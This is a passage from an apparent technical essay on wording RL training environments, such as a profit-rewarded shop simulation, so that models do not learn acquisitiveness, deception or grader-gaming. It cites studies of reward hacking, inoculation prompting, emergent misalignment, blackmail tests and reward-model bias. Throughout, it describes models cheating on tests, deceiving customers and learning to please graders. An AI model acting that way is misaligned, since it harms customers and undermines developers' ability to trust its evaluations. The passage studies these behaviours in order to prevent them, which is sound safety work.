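8. Take enough samples to catch rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves 1.4% of the time, as GPT-4o did on another of the sea-themed questions, a test of 100 answers will find nothing about one time in four.

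## Choosing and wording training environments

Tests can show that a trading game has changed a model's advice to charities, but only after the developer has paid for the training. To prevent the change, a designer can rename the displayed reward, add tasks in which money shouldn't take priority, use a wider mix of environments or change the grader. In this section, a choice is "tested" if an experiment varied it in RL and measured the effects outside the training environment. It is "partly tested" if the evidence comes from another kind of training or a closely related choice, and "inferred" if the only support is reasoning about the mechanism.

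### Training data as a bundle of rewarded concepts

A reward is a single number, but the answer that earns it has many properties. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward as a sum of smaller rewards, one for each concept. They start from a common form of RL that maximizes reward while penalizing drift from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that objective is

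π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If cᵢ measures how clearly an answer expresses concept i, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) · Σ log cᵢ(x,y) + a constant

so each concept makes its own contribution to the trained policy. Suppose a model that serves customers in a shop starts out equally likely to give three replies. With β = 1, the reward adds 1 for helping the customer and 1 for making a sale.

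| Reply | Reward | Before training | After training | After training without the reward for sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a suitable drill | 2 | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| Says the customer's old drill will do | 1 | 33% | 21% | 42% |
| Sells an unsuitable drill | 1 | 33% | 21% | 16% |

Removing the reward for sales makes unsuitable sales less likely. But training then rewards an honest sale no more than honest advice that loses one, so the model wouldn't learn to run a shop. The designer needs a way to teach the model to run a shop without teaching it to pursue sales everywhere.

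The framework is also a reason to check the data before training. Bhalla and colleagues compared the internal features of preferred and rejected answers in about 260,000 pairs from Dolci, an open dataset, and predicted which features DPO would strengthen. Across the whole dataset, their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes they later measured in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. With this check, they also found that some pairs taught the model to comply with unsafe requests.

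A designer could compare high-profit and low-profit runs of a trading game in the same way. This is only an inference, because in RL the model generates its own training data, which changes as the model changes.

### Four ways to explain a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues describe four interventions that "explain away" an unwanted concept, so that training has less reason to build it into the model.

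**Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward:

r′ = r − λ·s

The score s could measure how strongly a concept vector is active, and λ sets how much of s to subtract. Adding λs instead strengthens a wanted concept.

**Activation steering** adds the concept vector to the activations during training and stops afterwards. The steered model is already inclined to give answers that express the concept. The size of this inclination is

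A = log π₀(y|x, steered) − log π₀(y|x)

and the intervention in effect replaces r with r − λ·A.

**Inoculation prompting** replaces the vector with words. A prompt P asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and the developer removes it afterwards. If training pushes the model towards the same answers as before, the reward that remains to be learned is

r′ = r − β·[log π₀(y|x,P) − log π₀(y|x)]

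For example, suppose a model cheats 5% of the time without the prompt and 50% with it, and training raises either rate to 90%. Training then has to raise the log-odds of cheating by 5.1 without the prompt but only 2.2 with it, so less than half as much change can carry over into ordinary use.

**Data filtering** removes examples, or parts of them, that score highly for the concept. The equivalent in RL is to drop episodes or whole environments, as Anthropic did when it removed the business training from Claude Opus 4.8. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that filtering discards useful training when wanted and unwanted behaviour occur together. For example, the same episode may contain both an honest bargain and a dishonest one.

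In a first test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness in 5% of the training data. All four interventions reduced the traits, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. They then tried to reduce unwanted habits that training on Dolci produced without any planting. Reward shaping and token filtering were best at limiting heavy formatting, but targeting bold text often reduced tables and emoji too, so the concepts were not independent of each other, although the sum assumes they are.

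In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was also the only method that fairly consistently improved refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, and the researchers dropped it from that comparison. The best intervention produced a statistically reliable reduction in only one of four narrower habits, inventing web links. The other habits included flattering users who asked about physics.

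Money might be as hard to isolate as flattery about physics, because making a profit in a shop also involves planning, persuasion and persistence. All these experiments used DPO on style, refusals and persona. The interventions are partly tested at best as ways to limit what RL teaches about money, except for inoculation prompting, which researchers have tried in RL on reward hacking.

### Inoculation prompting in RL

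*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production RL. For example, a misbehaviour rate of 20% would fall to between 2% and 5%. The model still learned to hack, and the only change was that the prompt described hacking as something the developers allowed instead of as a violation.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Their inoculation prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case. The inoculated models hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. However, Jose and Stastny note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit.

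Inoculation also has several drawbacks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with inoculation exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt. The cheating almost disappeared once the researchers removed the added instruction. But a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at doing the task honestly, which is a serious problem when the environment is supposed to teach a skill.

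The inoculation prompt can also become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers even when the prompt called it a direct, honest assistant. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers, as it does in RL. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the exact inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers after training on the model's own text and 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning did not have this effect on the model trained on its own text.

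This could be a particular problem for a shop, because real shop owners might write instructions that resemble an inoculation prompt such as "make as much profit as you can by any means". The behaviour that training had confined to the prompt could then return when people use the model.

One response is to use a prompt that users can't type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a new token to stand for the unwanted trait, used it as the prompt during supervised fine-tuning, and removed it before the model was used. Their main tasks mostly involved bad advice on subjects such as extreme sports and finance. On these tasks, typing the English prompt brought back misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers from models trained with a standard method, and in at most 8% from models trained with theirs. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and they found that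 it hides the trait rather than removing it.

Choosing an inoculation prompt is also hard. A prompt that makes the untrained model misbehave more tends to inoculate better, but Anthropic reports that the relationship is noisy and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

### Changing what a concept means before RL

Inoculation gives the model an interpretation of its behaviour during RL. A developer might instead supply one before RL by training the model on documents. Model spec midtraining does this with documents about how the model is meant to behave. Jose and Stastny describe work by Li and others in which such training steered how models generalized between previously unconnected traits.

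Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could also break an existing connection, the one between reward hacking and misconduct. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, then ran the same kind of RL. Before RL, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But the documents seem to have made misalignment worse. After the model learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models trained without the documents. The researchers suggest, but don't establish, that the documents may have strengthened the connection they were meant to break.

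A second set of documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that then learned to hack came to express those positions. This is some of the most direct support for the weak form of the claim, because what a model had read about a behaviour changed what RL on that behaviour taught it. It also suggests a limit to what documents can do about money, since they might teach a model that a shop's balance belongs to its owner without undoing everything it has read about greed.

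Anthropic had more success with documents about good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In a test where a model could blackmail someone, the best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a small Claude model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later RL. But that RL also targeted harmlessness, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

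They also found that teaching a model reasons works better than only showing it good actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of temptation, including blackmail and sabotage. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered it to about 1%.

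The advice dataset was more like a charity's request for help than like the tests, in which the model itself faced temptation. For a trading game, this suggests adding conversations about when profit should give way to other concerns, and why. That idea is only partly tested, because this study did not reward the model for profit.

### Neutral and rotated names for the displayed reward

Replacing "dollars" with "plims" is the simplest change to the wording, but its benefit is only inferred. The model may still treat plims as a currency, as it might treat acorns, if the environment has suppliers, prices and debts. The designer could remove those too, but then the model would no longer practise business.

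A meaningless name can also acquire a meaning during training. In one control, Africa and Holmes used a new token that started as a copy of the word "thing" and wasn't trained separately before fine-tuning. Text resembling the token later brought back the unwanted trait. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a name affected behaviour: Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. A habit learned with plims could similarly depend on the word "plims".

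Rotating names, so that the same game displays dollars in one episode and points in another, should weaken the link between the learned behavior and any one name. But every version displays a number to raise, so that feature receives credit in every episode. In the simple policy with one weight per feature, suppose each game activates one feature for its name and another for displaying a number, and training continues until the log-odds of choosing the larger amount reach 4. Training with dollars alone gives each feature a weight of 2, while rotating four names equally gives the number feature a weight of 3.2 and each name feature 0.8.

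| Situation | Trained on dollars only | Trained on four names |
|---|---|---|
| The training game, in dollars | 98% | 98% |
| A choice about money with no number on display | 88% | 69% |
| A display of something new, such as followers | 88% | 96% |

Rotation makes this policy less inclined to seek money but more inclined to raise any number it observes. The calculation assumes that the four names have nothing else in common and that all features are equally strong. Real names would not meet these assumptions exactly.

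The most similar experiments varied the wording of inoculation prompts rather than the names of rewards. The essay *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that training with a fixed prompt can make everything the model learns, including wanted traits, depend on that prompt being present. Rephrasing the prompt during training made wanted traits appear more often when the prompt was absent, but unwanted traits returned too. Varying the reward's name might likewise lead a model to apply both its bargaining skill and its greed outside the game.

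### Tasks that reward giving up money

A designer can keep the money in the text and add tasks where getting more of it earns no reward. These counterexamples would reduce the credit that money receives, as the penalty on the bequest did in the three-feature policy. This approach has been only partly tested, because Cruz and colleagues used counterexamples for cues in a prompt, not for money that a model could pursue.

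In supervised fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing before responses that showed good behavior anyway, and report that this lowered misconduct further. The prompts called for ruthlessness, but the model did not learn to act on it. Similarly, a trading game could instruct the model to maximize its balance but reward it for paying a debt it owes.

Counterexamples can fail by teaching the model to behave well only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost vanished. They were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as code, though still rare at 0.41%.

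If every counterexample in a trading game involved a charity, the model might learn to be generous to charities and greedy with everyone else. Counterexamples should therefore be like the ordinary tasks except in the reason for giving up the money.

### A wider mix of environments

Varying the training environments might stop a habit from depending on one kind of prompt. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to environments that trained a model to refuse harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were useless for answering them. The model still improved faster on tests that involved tools. The gain was small but significant.

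This result is about how well good behaviour spreads, so it only partly tests whether a wider mix of environments limits the pursuit of money. Shops, hospitals and libraries have different quantities worth raising, so a habit of accumulating cash would get less reward across all three than in shops alone. But all three have graders, and the earlier calculation predicted that variety can help a strategy of pleasing the grader overtake narrow habits.

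Clear instructions can reduce that danger. If the library's prompt says that the town wants more children to borrow books, the model can earn its reward by following the prompt. If the prompt says only "manage the library" and a hidden grader counts loans, the model earns more reward by guessing what the grader counts. Adding ten environments of the second kind might be worse than adding none. The case for clear instructions is itself an inference from the conditions under which reward-seeking earns a model more reward.

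### Graders have pretrained concepts too

The grader may be a reward model, a language model trained on people's preferences to score answers. Pretraining then affects RL through both models. The policy's concepts help determine how an update generalizes, and the reward model's concepts help determine which answers receive reward.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and to many variations of that question. The Llama-based models ranked words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words for communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The underlying language models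 showed the same difference before being trained as reward models.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both base models on identical data. The gap shrank with more data, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. After 100,000 pairs, a gap remained between reward models based on Qwen and the others. A large gap also remained after more than 630,000 pairs in another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models, which were trained by a method that preserves more of the base model.

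The difference that graders inherit from their base models is well tested, but its effect on a trained policy's goals is inferred. The tests used one-word answers, which are very different from a shop's accounts. Still, a Llama-based grader might score a plan that promises success slightly higher, while a Gemma-based grader might favor one that looks after staff. RL repeats such small differences over thousands of updates. A designer could score the same hundred plans with both graders and examine the plans whose ranking changes most.

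Swapping the base model won't remove every bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A program that reads the shop's bank balance has none of these biases, but it can't detect how the shop made the money. Designers can have a program check the accounts and a model or person check the correspondence.

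Another approach is to add a label to the prompt that states how the answer will be judged. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses such labels to connect imperfect feedback with the behaviour developers want under stronger evaluation. Its two experiments are small and meant as a proof of concept. The labels might give a model more practice at adapting to its evaluator, so there is reason to measure reward-seeking before and after using them.

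### A shop rewarded for profit

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to manage a hardware shop. The model orders stock, sets prices and answers emails for 90 simulated days, with the bank balance on display. The reward is the profit on the last day. Training like this may encourage deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that optimizing language models for sales, votes or engagement with simulated audiences improved performance slightly but increased deception sharply.

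The first job is to list what profit rewards.

| Concept | How it earns profit in the simulation | Wanted outside the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Orders heaters before winter | Yes |
| Wariness | Refuses to pay a fake invoice | Yes |
| Hard bargaining | Gets a supplier to cut its price | Sometimes |
| Acquisitiveness | Keeps cash the owner would rather spend | No |
| Deception | Hides a defect from a customer who won't return | No |
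| Short-sightedness | Skips repairs in the final week | No |

The designer shouldn't rely on intuition alone, and could have the model play 16 runs from each of 100 starting positions before training. They can then use concept vectors and a human reader to compare the four most profitable runs from each position with the four least profitable. If the profitable runs contain more deception, rewarding profit also rewards deception. The designer can fix the problem in the last row of the table without a counterexample, by subtracting the cost of overdue repairs from the final profit.

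The first counterexample targets deception. The shop has bought 40 heaters to sell at $50 each and has sold 12 when it learns that the wiring is dangerous. The supplier is bankrupt, and no customer will complain within the 90 days. Recalling the heaters costs $600 in refunds and $1,400 in lost sales, so staying silent leaves the shop $2,000 richer. The grader rewards the recall, whatever the balance. A matched task has the same heaters and a similar email, but the fault is a misprint on the box, and selling the heaters earns the usual reward. The model has to distinguish the dangerous fault from the harmless one, because giving up money whenever a supplier writes about heaters would lose reward in the matched task.

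The second counterexample targets acquisitiveness. The owner asks the model to spend $3,000 on a wheelchair ramp before winter, and the ramp has no effect on sales in the simulation. The model is rewarded if the ramp is finished and the shop can pay its bills, and it gets no extra reward for a larger balance. In a matched task, the model is asked to save the same $3,000 for a delivery van.

The untrained model must get each of the two counterexamples right sometimes but not always, because attempts that all earn the same reward produce no update. The designer can vary the danger and the cost until the model's results are mixed on both.

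Next come the tests, which the designer should write before training and run on the original model too:

- The charity's choice between its fundraising campaign and its night shelter, asked with and without sums of money, in letters and in balance sheets.
- Requests for honest descriptions outside retail, such as a landlord's advertisement for a damp flat.
- A new shop selling different goods, to check that the model has learned the business.
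- Questions about whether an answer is right and whether the grader would accept it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured similar abilities in models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests, looking for what such training teaches before cheating becomes visible.

A comparison copy should train in the same shop, with the same balance displayed, but be rewarded for accurate stock records. If the two copies answer the charity question differently, the four-name test can help show whether the difference comes from money specifically or from any displayed number.

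The designer also needs to decide in advance what would count as a bad result. With 1,600 independent answers from each copy, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points when answers are evenly split, so a 5-point threshold is reasonable for the charity question if the difference appears in each of three training runs. The other thresholds depend on how much harm the behaviour could do.

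| Result, compared with the record-keeping copy | What the designer should change |
|---|---|
| Recommends the campaign at least 5 points more often, in letters as well as balance sheets | Add counterexamples about acquisitiveness in varied settings, then retrain from the original model |
| The same shift, but only in balance sheets | Vary the format of the shop's tasks and counterexamples |
| Hides the damp at least 2 points more often | Stop using profit alone as the reward, and grade the correspondence too |
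| Predicts the grader's verdict better and gives more wrong answers that it expects to pass | Repair the grader before adding any more environments |
| No shift, but no better at running the new shop | Restore some of the rewards for profit, because the environment no longer teaches the skill |

The threshold for hiding damp is lower than for the charity, so it needs more answers, about 5,000 from each copy if half the descriptions are dishonest and fewer if dishonesty is rare. Retraining from the original model also matters, because correcting the trained one with further examples might only teach it in which situations to behave well, as happened with GPT-4o and the insecure code.

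### What the safer shop costs

Each change removes something useful from the original environment. A model trained with plims instead of dollars gets less practice with invoices and tax. If it sees too many counterexamples, it may become a poor negotiator or treat every email about a defect as a test of character. So some of the defects should turn out to be trivial, and some honest decisions should be profitable.

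Counterexamples can also encourage a model to pursue whatever the grader rewards. A model rewarded for profit in one task and for a recall in another can earn more by working out which grader it faces. To make this unnecessary, the owner should instruct the model in both tasks to make a profit without selling anything dangerous. In a separate test, the designer can then keep those instructions and tell the model that the grader looks only at the balance. If the model stops issuing recalls, it has learned to follow the grader, and more tasks of the same kind could strengthen that habit.
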